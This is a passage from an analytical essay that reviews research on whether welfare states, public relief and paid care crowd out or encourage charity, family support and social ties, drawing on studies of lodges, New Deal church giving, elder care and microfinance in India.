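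They reasonably consider the cross-country research inconclusive, but their summary of it leans towards crowding out. They state that generous welfare states tend to have more social segregation, less volunteering and fewer close relationships, and they cite Gundelach and colleagues' Swiss study among the sources, although that study found no significant effect.

Their case for causation rests mainly on studies of particular programmes, which found that some benefits reduce paid work, discourage marriage or lead people to live in smaller households. These studies are better designed than the county comparison, but they don't measure how much people help each other. Two sisters who can afford separate flats because of a housing subsidy may help each other as much as before.

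The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the example closest to mutual aid, irrigation in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own canals had agreed on rules for sharing the water, and they grew more than farmers on nearby government-run systems, even though those systems had subsidies and better technology. Ostrom concluded that outside support had disrupted the bargaining through which farmers learn to cooperate. Her example shows that a service can damage cooperation when it takes over the task people were cooperating on. It is weaker evidence about pensions or child benefits, which leave people free to organise the rest of their lives together.

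### Did trust come first?

In 2011, the economists Andreas Bergh and Christian Bjørnskov reversed the institutional argument. They argued that a universal welfare state is easy to exploit, so voters will agree to pay for one only if they already believe that most people pay their taxes and don't cheat. Trusting societies would then build large welfare states, and the correlation would appear even if benefits had no effect on trust.

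Few surveys of trust exist from before the welfare state, so Bergh and Bjørnskov estimated historical trust from older national traits that tend to accompany it, such as cold winters and grammar rules about dropping pronouns. Countries with higher estimated trust had larger public sectors. The method works only if winters and grammar affect the public sector through trust alone, which is a strong assumption. Still, the argument that trust came before the welfare state is hard to dismiss, and van Oorschot and Arts admitted that they could not determine the order from their own data. Causation could also run in both directions.

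Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences, such as Swedish history or Greek religion, and can change the answer. Among the countries studied in *Volunteering and the State* (Hackl, Halla and Pruckner, 2009), Sweden had the highest rate of volunteering and some of the highest social spending, so spending seems to encourage volunteering. But when Hackl, Halla and Pruckner followed 24 rich countries from 1981 to 2000, they found that a rise in social spending equal to 1 percent of GDP went with a fall of 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points in the share of people who volunteer. About a third of people volunteered, so that would mean losing 5 to 9 percent of volunteers. Spending on families was an exception and went with more volunteering.

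These estimates deserve some suspicion. The same analysis implies that a one-point rise on an index of democracy cuts volunteering by a percentage point. The countries' scores ranged from 33 to 79, so moving from the lowest to the highest would cut volunteering by more than the entire share of people who volunteer. Each country also took part in at most four rounds of the survey, and with so few it is easy to mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of spending.

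*The crowding in hypothesis revisited* (Visser, Gesthuizen and Scheepers, 2018) uses seven rounds of the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2015, with 269,553 respondents in 31 countries. When a country raised social spending by 1 percent of GDP, its people became 0.25 percentage points more likely to meet friends, relatives or colleagues at least monthly, and 0.79 points more likely to have someone to discuss intimate matters with. In Ireland, where spending varied most, the difference between the lowest and highest years would correspond to a rise of about 2 points in meeting people monthly and 6.5 points in having someone to confide in.

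They then checked whether each type of spending helped the people it was meant for. When countries spent more on health care, people in poor health had more confidants. The same was true of pensions for retired people, and of spending on social exclusion for people struggling on their incomes. No type of spending significantly increased how often its target group met others, although most had seemed to in comparisons between countries. The analysis of changes within countries also did not adjust for the year of the survey. Spending was rising over the period, so if having a confidant was also becoming more common across Europe, that trend could explain some of the link between the two.

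The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, and they cover different decades. A government might take over some of what volunteers do while giving people the money and peace of mind to see their friends, which would be specialisation. A third study, by Kathryne Brewer, Hans Oh and Shilpi Sharma, looked at changes in trust. According to JEC Republicans, trust and the size of government rose together in one version of the analysis, but the link was no longer significant in another that allowed for more factors.

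Randomly assigned benefits would provide better evidence. Ackermann and colleagues suggest studying basic income lotteries, in which chance decides who receives a regular payment. A lottery could show whether money and security make winners volunteer more or see more of their friends. It could not easily test Nisbet's fear or Rothstein's hope, because both concern what happens when everyone in a society knows that the state will provide. A few hundred winners would still live among neighbours who don't receive the payment.

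## Did public relief replace charity and gifts within families?

Historians and economists have been able to track lodge insurance, church charity and gifts between relatives as public relief grew, because money leaves better records than favours do. Their studies can show what happens to one particular kind of help when the state starts to provide it, which surveys of whole countries cannot. Relief replaced some of this help, but estimates of how much range from almost none among rural Chinese pensioners to more than four-fifths among old people in Mexico City. The decline of the lodges, which critics of the welfare state cite most often, is one of the weaker examples of relief replacing other help.

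### Lodges and friendly societies

Members of a British friendly society or an American fraternal lodge paid dues into a common fund, which supported them when they were too sick to work and paid out when they died. They also elected officers, performed rituals and, in some orders, swore to support one another. A lodge was therefore partly an insurer with fixed benefits and partly a mutual aid group. Britain had 6 million friendly society members in 1904, according to *The Friendly Planet* (Downing, 2015), a history of these societies around the English-speaking world. American membership grew from 6 million in 1899 to almost 10.6 million in 1907, according to *Reciprocal Aid* (Shepherd, 2024), although many people belonged to more than one lodge.

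The historian David Beito makes the best-known case that the state displaced lodges in *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State* (2000). He estimates that at least a third of American men belonged to a lodge in 1910, and argues that lodges lost their main purpose once people no longer needed their help. No state had workers' compensation or mothers' pensions, which supported poor mothers raising children alone, in 1910, but nearly every state had both by 1931. In 1915 the magazine of the Eagles, a large order, warned that such programmes were "lessening the popular appeal of our beneficial features". The Security Benefit Association closed its Kansas orphanage in the 1930s, citing a lack of demand because public funds now supported dependent children. It later closed its home for the elderly for the same reason.

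The orphanage is a convincing case of crowding out because the people who ran it said why they closed it. For the lodges as a whole, Beito concedes that the effect of the welfare state is hard to trace. He lists other possible causes of their decline, including competition from commercial insurers, the appeal of radio and cinema, and a campaign by doctors against lodge contracts. Many lodges hired a doctor to treat all their members, and from the 1910s medical associations punished doctors who took these contracts and pressed hospitals to turn lodge patients away.

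A more serious problem is that the two largest fraternal orders that paid sick benefits were leaving sickness insurance before American governments offered any to replace it. Emery (2000), in *Fraternal Societies*, a review of Beito's book, points out that the book says little about these two orders and draws mostly on life insurance orders after the First World War. The Knights of Pythias stopped requiring its lodges to pay a fixed sick benefit in the 1890s. The Odd Fellows had called the benefit its "distinguishing characteristic" in 1863, but let it shrink for at least three decades and dropped the requirement in 1925.

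The lodges' finances may explain more. Most American lodges that sold life insurance kept no reserves and collected money from the surviving members whenever one died. This was cheap while members were young. In 1896, a typical large order charged about $10 a year for each $1,000 of cover, while leading commercial companies charged about $20 at age 25 and $48 at age 50. But costs rose as members aged, and an order that failed to attract young people was in trouble. From 1912, state laws forced the orders to build up reserves, and Downing argues that they could no longer compete. If he is right, government contributed to their decline, but by regulating insurers rather than helping the poor. Other economic historians dispute how fragile the lodges were. Herbert Emery and George Emery, for instance, found that Odd Fellows' lodges in British Columbia were very unlikely to collapse.

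Britain provides a better test, because the state entered sickness insurance on a known date. The National Insurance Act of 1911 made cover compulsory for manual workers and others on low pay, and it allowed friendly societies and commercial insurers to administer the scheme. By 1914 it covered some 12 million workers. Friendly societies had previously insured only 5 million of them, so the other 7 million had no friendly society cover to crowd out. The societies had voted on new members and looked into their pasts, partly to keep out people who were likely to claim often. A compulsory scheme could include people whom the societies would have refused or who could not afford the dues.

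The societies' existing business did not collapse either. The Foresters, one of the two largest orders, had 531,107 purely voluntary members in 1911 and 610,772 at the end of 1912, not counting those who joined through the state scheme. Running the scheme brought in new people who could be sold extra cover. Downing calls the period an "Indian summer", although some historians think the paperwork damaged the lodges. Harris (2018), in *Social Policy by Other Means?*, suggests that state welfare was more a response to the societies' difficulties than their cause. Societies in their national conference had 5.8 million members in total in 1910 and 7.3 million voluntary members in 1938, though some of that increase came from the conference growing from 47 to 92 societies.

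Membership is a poor measure of the ties between members, however. Downing found that English lodges grew large and met less often from the mid-nineteenth century, and that few members attended. By the time state support began, many friendly societies had already become formal services on their own, and a man might have paid dues for twenty years without knowing anyone in the lodge who would sit with him when he was ill. Lodges in Australia and New Zealand were smaller and still sociable at the start of the twentieth century, partly because the movement there was younger and newcomers needed somewhere to meet people.

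### Church charity

American churches once provided more aid than state and local governments. In 1926, congregations spent more than $150 million on things other than their own upkeep, while those governments spent about $60 million on charity. Church charity fell sharply during the 1930s as President Roosevelt's New Deal expanded public relief. But the Depression could explain both changes, since churchgoers had less to give and more people needed relief.

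Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, found a way to separate the effect of relief on church charity from the effect of the Depression. They used the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations, which accounted for more than a fifth of American churches, to work out how much the churches in each state gave away each year from 1929 to 1939. They then looked for differences in relief that did not depend on how poor a state was, and found one that came from politics. A state tended to get more New Deal money if its congressman had served for a long time on the House Appropriations Committee, which decides on federal spending. If churches in such states cut their charity more than churches elsewhere, the extra relief is a more likely cause than the Depression.

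Churches cut their charity more where New Deal relief was higher, by about 3 cents for each extra dollar of relief. Because church charity at the start of the period equalled only about 10 percent of what the New Deal would eventually cost, this amounted to a 30 percent cut, enough to account for virtually all of the decline in church charity between 1933 and 1939. Gruber and Hungerman repeated the analysis using differences in state constitutions, some of which made it harder to raise money for relief and so to claim matching federal funds, and found a similar, somewhat larger effect.

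Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A poor family would care mainly about the 3 percent, because each dollar of relief left it with about 97 cents more help in total. Someone worried about parish life would care about the 30 percent. The 3 percent was also bound to be small to some extent, because churches had spent 10 cents for every dollar of the New Deal and so could not have cut more than 10. The help that a very large service crowds out will always seem small as a share of that service.

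The yearbooks don't separate local charity from foreign missions and other outside spending, and they omit the Catholic Church. They also record money rather than time, so a congregation that gave less might have gone on cooking for its sick members. Still, the study avoids a serious error in earlier research. Roberts reported in 1984 that private relief in American cities fell dramatically under the New Deal, but his figures for the years before 1933 counted public money handed out by private agencies as private relief. In August 1933, the federal government ordered that only public agencies distribute public funds, so recorded private relief fell whether or not people gave less.

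Church help can also return when the state withdraws. A 1996 law made many immigrants who were not citizens ineligible for food stamps and other benefits. *Are church and state substitutes?* (Hungerman, 2005) used the records of more than 11,000 Presbyterian congregations from 1994 to 2000 to see whether churches changed their behaviour more in places with many non-citizens. Donations and spending on community projects rose there. If other denominations responded in the same way, churches replaced only between 20 and 38 cents of each dollar the government cut. Some of the help came back, unlike the punctuality of the Israeli day-care parents. In later work, Hungerman found that this substitution occurred mostly in homogeneous communities, so a mixed neighbourhood might get less of its help back.

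### Donors and fundraisers

Economists have also tested crowding out in the laboratory. Participants receive a small sum to divide between themselves and a shared cause, and the experimenter takes part of it as a compulsory contribution, like a tax. On average, each extra dollar of tax reduces voluntary giving by 64 cents (95 percent confidence interval 58 to 70 cents). *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, summarises the meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that produced this figure. Studies of real donations had mostly produced estimates near zero, as Gruber and Hungerman noted, and some found crowding in, an increase in giving.

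Laboratory conditions explain some of the gap. Participants are told exactly how much the "government" has contributed, whereas most real donors have little idea how much public funding a charity receives. Participants also share the cause with only a few other people, so they can see that their own gifts matter. But studies of real donations are biased in the other direction. A natural disaster increases both donations and public funding to the Red Cross, which can make grants appear to attract gifts. De Wit and colleagues conclude that there is little point in looking for a single crowding-out effect. Help between neighbours may resemble the laboratory in one respect, because people notice when their neighbours stop calling them, while donors seldom read a charity's accounts.

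Much of the fall in donations may happen because charities do less fundraising when they receive grants. Andreoni and the economist Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. According to NBER's summary, about 53 of those 75 cents came from reduced fundraising. Many managers aim for a yearly target rather than the largest possible sum, so a grant lets them stop fundraising early. They also have reason to keep fundraising costs low, because websites that rate charities consider those costs.

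The pattern was similar at more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Private giving fell by almost as much as the charities received in government grants, and reduced fundraising explained 64 percent of the drop. The fall in individual giving came entirely from fundraising events such as gala dinners, while direct donations from individuals rose.

As with the Salvation Army's bell ringers, giving depended heavily on being asked, so the fall in donations doesn't necessarily mean that donors had become less generous. But their willingness to give might not last if they go years without being asked. German charities that lost public funding found it increasingly hard to raise money from other sources, according to a 2019 study by Schubert and Boenigk that de Wit and colleagues cite. They attribute this to a "starvation cycle", in which a charity spends too little on the staff and systems that would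 bring in money.

### Gifts within families

Charity usually passes between strangers. Money sent between relatives is closer to mutual aid, and for many people in poor countries it takes the place of a pension or unemployment benefit. In the United States, Cox and Jakubson estimated in 1995 that an extra dollar of welfare reduced gifts between relatives by only 12 cents. A review by Nikolov and Bonci focuses mainly on low- and middle-income countries. Of the 29 studies from those countries that tested for crowding out, 23 found it. The median estimate of crowding out was 46 percent for means-tested assistance, 27 percent for pensions, and 21 percent for other insurance, including health cover.

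A high estimate comes from Mexico City, which paid residents aged 70 and over about $60 a month, or 30 percent of the average recipient's income. Juarez estimated in 2009 that private support fell by 86 percent of the payment. A recipient would then have lost about $52 a month in gifts and been only $8 better off. The relatives who had been supporting her would, in effect, have received the rest. This is a poor result for a programme meant to help old people, but relatives with children to feed may have welcomed it.

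Other well-known estimates are harder to interpret. Nikolov and Bonci report that pensions displaced 20 to 40 percent of private transfers to elderly black South Africans, and that unemployment insurance displaced 91 percent of private transfers in the Philippines. These percentages are shares of the gifts, while the American figure of 12 cents is a share of the benefit. The two measures can differ greatly, as they did for the New Deal churches. The Philippine figure comes from a 1995 study by Cox and Jimenez and applies to unemployed men in cities. They calculated it from how gifts varied with income in a 1988 survey, so it is closer to a prediction than a measurement of what happened after a benefit was introduced.

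Some studies that tracked what happened when a benefit was introduced found much less crowding out. China introduced its rural pension in some communities before others, so researchers could compare people over 60 who could get it with those who could not. Nikolov and Adelman found that children were only slightly less likely to send money to parents who could get the pension, and Cheng and colleagues found no crowding out. In Vietnam, social assistance had no detectable effect on private gifts, although the estimate was imprecise.

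Nikolov and Bonci suggest several reasons for the differences, including the strength of family ties and the size of the benefit. Poverty also seems to matter. In China, crowding out was larger among poor households, as the altruistic account would predict if their relatives had been giving because of need. Differences between men and women don't form a clear pattern. In Bangladesh, gifts fell more when the recipient was a man, but in South Africa, when the recipient was a woman.

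Nikolov and Bonci attribute the low American figures to rich countries' long experience of public benefits, which they say has gradually eroded informal support and left less for a new benefit to displace. If they are right, the 12 cents leaves out the support that earlier benefits had already displaced. They don't test this explanation, however, and American families still give less in some circumstances when public benefits rise. Schoeni estimated in 2002 that each dollar of unemployment insurance reduced what parents gave their adult children by 20 to 40 cents. One way to test the explanation would be to follow a single country from its first public pension onwards and see whether the effect of each further increase gets smaller.

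### When public money brings in more help

Nepal is the only country where Nikolov and Bonci count a study as showing crowding in. Households there that received public transfers in the mid-1990s were up to 21 percent more likely to also receive private ones. Sung Jin Kang, who did the study, suggested that public benefits were too rare, and private gifts too small, for one to displace the other. That would be a better explanation for a lack of crowding out than for an increase in private giving. Nikolov and Bonci also read the result as a sign of stronger family relationships, but this goes beyond the evidence because relatives can send more money while visiting less.

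A footnote in their review describes a second case, a study of pensioners in Chinese cities by Chen and colleagues. Private gifts fell slightly for those with the smallest and largest pensions, but rose for those in between and rose overall. The exchange account allows for such a rise, but the study doesn't establish that exchange caused it.

Welfare spending may also redirect giving instead of reducing it. In studies cited by de Wit and colleagues, donors in countries with high social spending give no less in total but give more to "expressive" organisations, such as arts and campaigning groups. Charities that help the poor would see this shift as crowding out, even though donors overall have only changed which causes they support.

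The best evidence of crowding in comes from Britain's National Lottery, which must pass 28 percent of its revenue to charities. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for large grants made between 2002 and 2005. A panel of citizens scored each application and then met to choose the winners. Some charities won grants while others with similar or better scores did not. The researchers compared how the incomes of these charities changed, which let them largely rule out the possibility that the winners were just better run.

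The grants did not displace all of the winners' other income and seem to have increased it, especially at charities with incomes below £1 million a year. The gain lasted well beyond the year of the award. A grant may have reassured donors that a little-known charity was sound, which would also explain why the Canadians who gave directly gave more. The terms of the grants probably mattered too, because applicants typically asked for money to start a distinct new activity, not to fund work that existing donors were already paying for.

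## Do paid carers replace the family?

A paid carer is a closer precedent for AI than a pension, because a carer provides attention as well as practical help. A carer who helps an old man wash every morning also asks how he slept, and may notice that he has stopped eating. His daughter may once have done all of this. If she visits less because the carer comes, he could lose her company as well as her help.

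According to *Projected costs of informal care for older people in England*, surveys from 2011 to 2018 found that about a fifth of people aged 65 and over received informal care, for an average of 21 hours a week. Care services seem to take over some of the housework and personal care that relatives would otherwise do, but estimates of how much vary widely, and researchers have rarely checked whether relatives visit less.

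### Help in five countries

The OASIS project, which studied old age and family support, surveyed 6,106 city residents in Norway, England, Germany, Spain and Israel in 2000 and 2001. About a third of them were 75 or older. Interviewers asked respondents who, if anyone, had helped them in the past year with housework, with transport or shopping, or with personal care such as washing and dressing.

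*Familie im Wohlfahrtsstaat* (Motel-Klingebiel and Tesch-Römer, 2006) used the answers to test four hypotheses. Two of them, substitution and encouragement, are the same as crowding out and crowding in. The mixed responsibility hypothesis predicts that where services are more generous, more old people will get help from both relatives and services. The functional differentiation hypothesis adds that relatives and services will each specialise in the tasks they do best.

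The table gives the percentage of people aged 75 and over who received help from each source. The last column adds together those helped by family alone and those helped by both.

| Country | Family only | Both | Services only | Either or both | Any family help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 11 | 18 | 25 | 54 | 29 |
| England | 23 | 15 | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| Israel | 17 | 8 | 24 | 49 | 25 |
| Germany | 29 | 3 | 12 | 44 | 32 |
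| Spain | 36 | 2 | 4 | 42 | 38 |

In Norway 43 percent had help from a service, compared with 6 percent in Spain. Family help differed much less, at 29 percent in Norway and 38 percent in Spain. Some of that gap is due to the Norwegians' better health rather than to services. They averaged 68 out of 100 on a scale of physical health, while the other countries averaged between 49 and 56. After adjusting for health, age, marital status, education and class, Motel-Klingebiel and Tesch-Römer found no significant difference between Norwegians and Germans in how likely they were to rely on family alone.

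Israelis were still less likely to do so. The difference stopped being significant only after a further adjustment for how many children people had and whether they thought the family or the state should look after the old. Motel-Klingebiel and Tesch-Römer concluded that services had not displaced families. *Welfare states do not crowd out the family* (2005), an earlier paper from the project, agreed and stressed that old people received more help in total where services were strong.

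The adjustment for people's views is the weak point. Israelis had more children than anyone else in the survey, which should have brought them more family help, so their views probably explain most of the change. If Israelis had come to look to the state because of years of public services, adjusting for their views would hide crowding out. Motel-Klingebiel and Tesch-Römer acknowledge this possibility, but a single round of interviews is not enough to test it. They also found that people who favoured state responsibility received less help from relatives without getting more from services.

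Their evidence for functional differentiation is weaker, because they analysed the three kinds of task together and so could not show who did which. Daatland and Lowenstein (2005), in *Intergenerational solidarity and the family–welfare state balance*, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same survey. They thought services had helped parents and children become more independent of each other, and that family solidarity differed between countries more in character than in strength.

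### Parents with something to give

Nisbet expected the state to weaken families by making relatives less useful to one another. In *There is more to receiving than needing*, Künemund and Rein argue that the state can make old people more useful to their families. A mother with a decent pension can help her son with a deposit on a flat, and a father can mind his grandchildren. Children who receive such help tend to give something back, sometimes many years later. Künemund and Rein also suggest that relatives may grow closer when the old no longer have to depend on the young.

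State care could crowd out family help by weakening people's sense of duty. If the state takes responsibility for care over a long period, people may slowly stop thinking of it as the family's job. But this would end family help only where duty was the sole reason for it, and children also help out of affection or to return help they have received.

Künemund and Rein tested the argument using a survey in which older people in the United States, Canada, Britain, West Germany and Japan reported whether their children helped them when they were ill, looked after their house, drove them places or gave them money. West Germany had the most generous pensions of the five. Among parents who did not live with a child, West Germans were the most likely to receive help and Americans the least. This is evidence against the idea that generous welfare states always drive out family help, but five countries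 are too few to establish that they encourage it.

Künemund and Rein then looked at whether parents who gave more also received more. In Canada and the United States, parents who babysat for their children were about twice as likely to get frequent help from them, and the link seemed stronger in the other three countries. They adjusted for health, money worries and the number of children, but they had no survey data on how far away the children lived. A grandmother who lives near her son can easily babysit, and he can easily drive her to the doctor, regardless of what either feels they owe. Babysitting also depends more on time and health than on a good pension. The test therefore supports the claim that giving and receiving go together, but not that public money starts the exchange.

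### More helpers, fewer hours

Services may increase the number of relatives who help while reducing how much each one does. Brandt (2011), in *Intergenerational Help and Public Assistance in Europe*, found this pattern in a 2004 survey of about 30,000 people aged 50 and over in eleven countries. She examined practical help, such as housework, repairs, gardening, transport and paperwork, given to parents and adult children in other households. She left out personal care and gifts of money.

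Danish respondents helped 37 percent of their living parents, and Spanish respondents helped 13 percent. But helpers in Denmark and Sweden spent two to three hours a week on a parent, while those in Greece and Italy spent about seven to nine. Similarly, help to adult children was about five times as common in Denmark and Sweden as in Spain, but took around three hours a week in the north and more than ten in the south. Where public services were more extensive, people were more likely to help their parents and adult children, but helpers gave fewer hours, even after Brandt adjusted for health, money, distance and family size.

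She attributes this to specialisation. When a service does the regular, demanding work, relatives can help occasionally, when it suits them. Without one, a daughter who spends every afternoon caring for her mother has little time to help anyone else, so heavy care may itself crowd out lighter favours.

The total amount of help may hardly differ between Denmark and Spain. If Danish helpers gave 2.5 hours a week and Spanish helpers gave 8, every 100 pairings would produce about 93 hours a week in Denmark and 104 in Spain. The Danish hours would come from nearly three times as many people.

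People's reasons for helping differed too. Fewer than 5 percent of Danes said they helped out of obligation, and about 45 percent said they helped because they enjoyed it. In Spain, about 45 percent named obligation and 20 percent enjoyment. Many people did not return the questionnaire with these questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

Brandt's comparison did not count help to a parent in the same household, so it left out, for example, a Spanish daughter whose mother had moved in with her. With only eleven countries, Brandt could test just one measure of public support at a time. She also could not tell whether the services had shaped family customs or the other way around.

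### What happens when paid care increases

Comparing individuals within one country avoids some of these problems but raises another, because frail people need more help of every kind. In England, 10 percent of people over 75 who had a home help also received care from someone they lived with, compared with 11 percent of those without one. Home helps may have replaced none of this care, or their clients may have been so frail that many more of them would otherwise have relied on a relative. To find out, economists look for differences in paid care that don't depend on how frail people are.

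In France, local councils set the prices that many home care agencies charge, so prices vary by area. In 2015, the cheapest regulated hour cost about €12 in one area and almost €22 in another. Perdrix and Roquebert (2021), in *Does the amount of formal care affect informal care?*, studied 2,648 people over 60 who already had paid help at home. People bought more hours where care was cheaper, and each additional hour a week reduced their probability of receiving informal care by 2.6 percentage points. Among people who still received informal care, the number of informal hours did not change significantly.

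Perdrix and Roquebert call the effect near zero, but its size depends on how much paid care a person already gets. They measured proportional increases in care, and the 2.6 points per hour is an average over an 11-hour increase. On the same estimate, going from two hours to three would reduce the chance of informal care by about 12 points, and going from seven to eight by about 4. The local price was also a rather weak predictor of how much care people used, which makes all these figures less reliable.

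Carrino and colleagues, however, found that paid care increased family care in Austria, Belgium, Germany and France, according to Perdrix and Roquebert. The Carrino study included people who had no paid care to begin with. A carer's first visit might alert relatives that something is wrong, or create paperwork for them, whereas on later visits the carer might do work that relatives would otherwise have done. This could explain why the two results differ, but neither study tested it.

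The estimate for England is much larger. *The impact of formal care provision on informal care receipt* (Saloniki, Nizalova and colleagues, 2024) used surveys from 1991 to 2009 to compare people over 75 in regions where home help was more or less common. In its main models, having a home help reduced the probability of receiving care from someone in the same household by 43 to 48 percentage points.

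Taken literally, this would mean that more than half of the people with a home help would otherwise have been getting care from someone they lived with, when only 10 percent actually were. That is hard to believe, because people in larger households were less likely to have a home help, and someone who lives alone has no one at home whose care a home help could replace. The effect was also not significant in two of the three versions of a simpler model. The estimate may well have the right direction, but there is little reason to trust its size.

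Even by this estimate, most of the paid care adds to informal care rather than replacing it. Saloniki and colleagues calculated that home help costing £196 a week would save £39 worth of informal care, or 20 pence for each pound spent. They had too little data to say whether home help affected the care given by children who lived elsewhere.

In the United States, expanding publicly funded home care temporarily led relatives to provide more care themselves. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has gradually expanded care at home through schemes called waivers. *Formal long-term care expansions and their ripple effects on family care* (2026) compares states that expanded them at different times between 1998 and 2018, using about 20,600 observations of people aged 40 to 70. After an expansion, the share who gave any informal care rose by 5 percentage points,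 or 14 percent. The share who helped with errands also rose by 5 points, and the share who gave personal care rose by 2. These increases disappeared within two to three years.

The likely reason is that the waivers replaced another formal service, the nursing home. Liu and Zai (2023) point out in *The Unintended Effect of Medicaid Aging Waivers on Informal Caregiving* that the waivers encourage old people to stay at home instead of moving into one. A nursing home provides meals and supervision around the clock, but someone who has a carer for a few hours a day still needs help with shopping and at weekends. The American result therefore doesn't contradict the French one. A few hours of paid care may reduce what relatives do for a mother who would have stayed at home anyway, and increase it for one who would otherwise have moved into a nursing home.

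Relatives also step in when the state cuts support. After Japan cut care benefits for one group of recipients, their informal carers took on more care, just as some American churches gave more after the welfare cuts of 1996. But the Japanese carers' own wellbeing suffered, so the fact that they stepped in doesn't mean the cut was harmless.

### When a service replaces self-care

Paid care can also displace things that people were doing for themselves. The strongest evidence comes from Israel, where the state subsidises care at home for old people who have difficulty with everyday activities. Applicants are randomly assigned to evaluators, some of whom are more lenient than others, so economists could compare similar people who did and did not receive the subsidy. They linked the applications to the tax records of applicants and their adult children.

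The results apply to borderline applicants, whom a lenient evaluator would approve and a strict one would refuse. Among them, the subsidy raised the probability of dying within a year by 5.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 8.9). It had no detectable effect on their children's employment or earnings.

The economists attribute this to the service crowding out self-care. A woman who can still cook and dress herself, slowly and with some pain, gets exercise from doing so. If a carer does these things for her, she may move less, lose strength, and soon be unable to do them at all. Someone who already couldn't get out of bed would have much less to lose, so the finding does not mean that home care harms most of its recipients.

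The deaths fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the records did not include who cooked, how much anyone walked, or how much family members helped. A son with a full-time job could have stopped visiting his father on the way home without any change in his tax return, and the father might then have had nobody to notice that he was ill. The estimates for children's work are also imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of 5 percentage points in the share who work to a rise of 4, and the range for earnings is wider still.

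If the economists are right, surveys of informal help don't measure one of the more serious harms of a service. A person who stops doing something for herself has not lost anyone's help, and she may be grateful for the carer. The harm would only become visible when her health got worse.

### Do relatives visit less?

Paid carers most clearly take over housework and personal care. In the French survey, multiplying paid hours by about 2.7 reduced the probability of informal help with daily activities by 25 percentage points. The decline was clear for help from women, who do more of this work, but not for help from men.

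Paid care was also associated with less family care in China. *Impact of Formal Care Use on Informal Care from Children* studied old people in Shanghai who received an average of 3.9 hours of insured care a week. Their children's care fell by 12.4 hours a week, including 5.5 hours of housework and 4.6 of personal care, but less than one hour of errands and similar tasks. Other changes in the family may explain part of the drop, since it would be surprising if each paid hour replaced three unpaid ones. The smaller drop in errands is plausible, because a carer can wash and cook at a fixed time, while errands come up unpredictably.

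The effect of paid care on companionship is harder to judge. Perdrix and Roquebert found no significant effect on moral support from informal carers, the closest measure of emotional support in these studies. Their best estimate was a fall of 7 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 30 to a rise of 17, so a large fall is possible. In Shanghai, the time children spent supervising their parents fell by about two hours a week, and families had presumably spent some of that time chatting or watching television together.

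There are better reasons to think that contact falls less than hands-on care. French parents who used more paid care were no less likely to live with a child. In northern Europe, where services provide the most support, more people help their parents than elsewhere. The kind of practical help Brandt counted nearly always involves seeing parents or at least talking to them.

This evidence doesn't count visits. Perdrix and Roquebert note that old people with more paid care may stop describing what their relatives do as care. If a daughter who used to come every Tuesday to clean now comes only for coffee, a survey will record that her mother has lost an informal carer, whether the daughter still visits every week or only every other week.

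## Can a service weaken ties among people who never use it?

Pensions, poor relief and paid care mostly affect the people who receive them and those who would otherwise have helped them. But in Kranton's model of favours and markets, people who never use a service can lose help too. The strongest evidence for such a spillover comes from India, where economists mapped who helped whom before and after microfinance (small loans to people whom ordinary banks seldom serve) arrived.

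### Small loans in Karnataka and Hyderabad

*Changes in Social Network Structure* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) covers two places. The first is rural Karnataka, in southern India, where a lender called BSS planned to open in 75 villages. In 2006, before BSS arrived, the economists asked adults whose houses they visited, who lent them money or rice, who gave them important advice and whom they prayed with. BSS had reached 43 of the villages by the end of 2010, when a crisis in the industry halted its expansion. In 2012, the economists asked the same questions again in all 75 villages.

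The researchers counted two households as tied if anyone in one had any of twelve kinds of contact with anyone in the other. In the villages that BSS never reached, about 11 percent of possible pairs had a tie at the start. In the villages where BSS opened, the chance of a tie between two households fell by 11 percent, or 1.3 percentage points, relative to the other villages (p = 0.077). BSS did not choose villages at random and tended to reach larger ones, so the comparison assumes that ties would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups. Adjusting for village size, caste and wealth made little difference.

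The second place, the city of Hyderabad, had a randomized experiment. A lender called Spandana picked 52 of 104 neighbourhoods at random to enter in 2006, and entered the rest two years later. All its lending stopped in 2010 after the state government intervened. By then the early neighbourhoods had received four years of lending and the late ones a year and a half, so the experiment compares more microfinance with less. In the 2012 survey, two years after the lending stopped, the early neighbourhoods had 22 percent fewer ties than the late ones (p = 0.062).

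Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. If microfinance had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as Karnataka's about 8 times in 100, and one at least as large as Hyderabad's about 6 times in 100. The 2021 working paper by Banerjee and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.048 for Hyderabad, just below the threshold, so modest changes to the analysis can change whether the result is significant.

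The two results are more convincing together because the economists had decided what to look for before they examined Hyderabad's networks. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, gives a joint p-value of about 0.03. That p-value doesn't account for the possibility that ties in the two groups of Karnataka villages were already changing at different rates.

### Ties between people unlikely to borrow

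Only 18.5 percent of households in the Karnataka villages with microfinance took a loan, so most ties were between households that had not borrowed. If only borrowers' ties had declined, borrowers would have had to lose 47 percent of their ties to account for the overall decline, which is hard to believe.

To find out who had lost ties, Banerjee and colleagues had to compare non-borrowers with similar people in villages where nobody could borrow from BSS. Using data from the villages with microfinance, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict which households would borrow. The data included whether a household had a woman aged 18 to 57, as BSS required, and how close the household was to the teachers, shopkeepers and other local leaders whom BSS had told about the loans. They then used the predictions to divide the households in all 75 villages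 into likely and unlikely borrowers. They did the same in Hyderabad with 19 other facts, including whether a family owned a business.

The main surprise was that unlikely borrowers lost ties to each other. In villages without microfinance, 48.2 percent of the ties between two unlikely borrowers lasted from the first survey to the second. Where BSS had opened, the figure was 5.8 points lower (p = 0.002). The share that lasted was also about 5 points lower for ties between a likely and an unlikely borrower, and about 2 points lower for ties between two likely borrowers, though that last difference could be chance. New ties between unlikely borrowers formed in 7.5 percent of unconnected pairs without microfinance and 5.2 percent with it. In Hyderabad, two unlikely borrowers had a 2.7 percent chance of being tied in the late neighbourhoods, and 0.7 points less in the early ones (p = 0.004).

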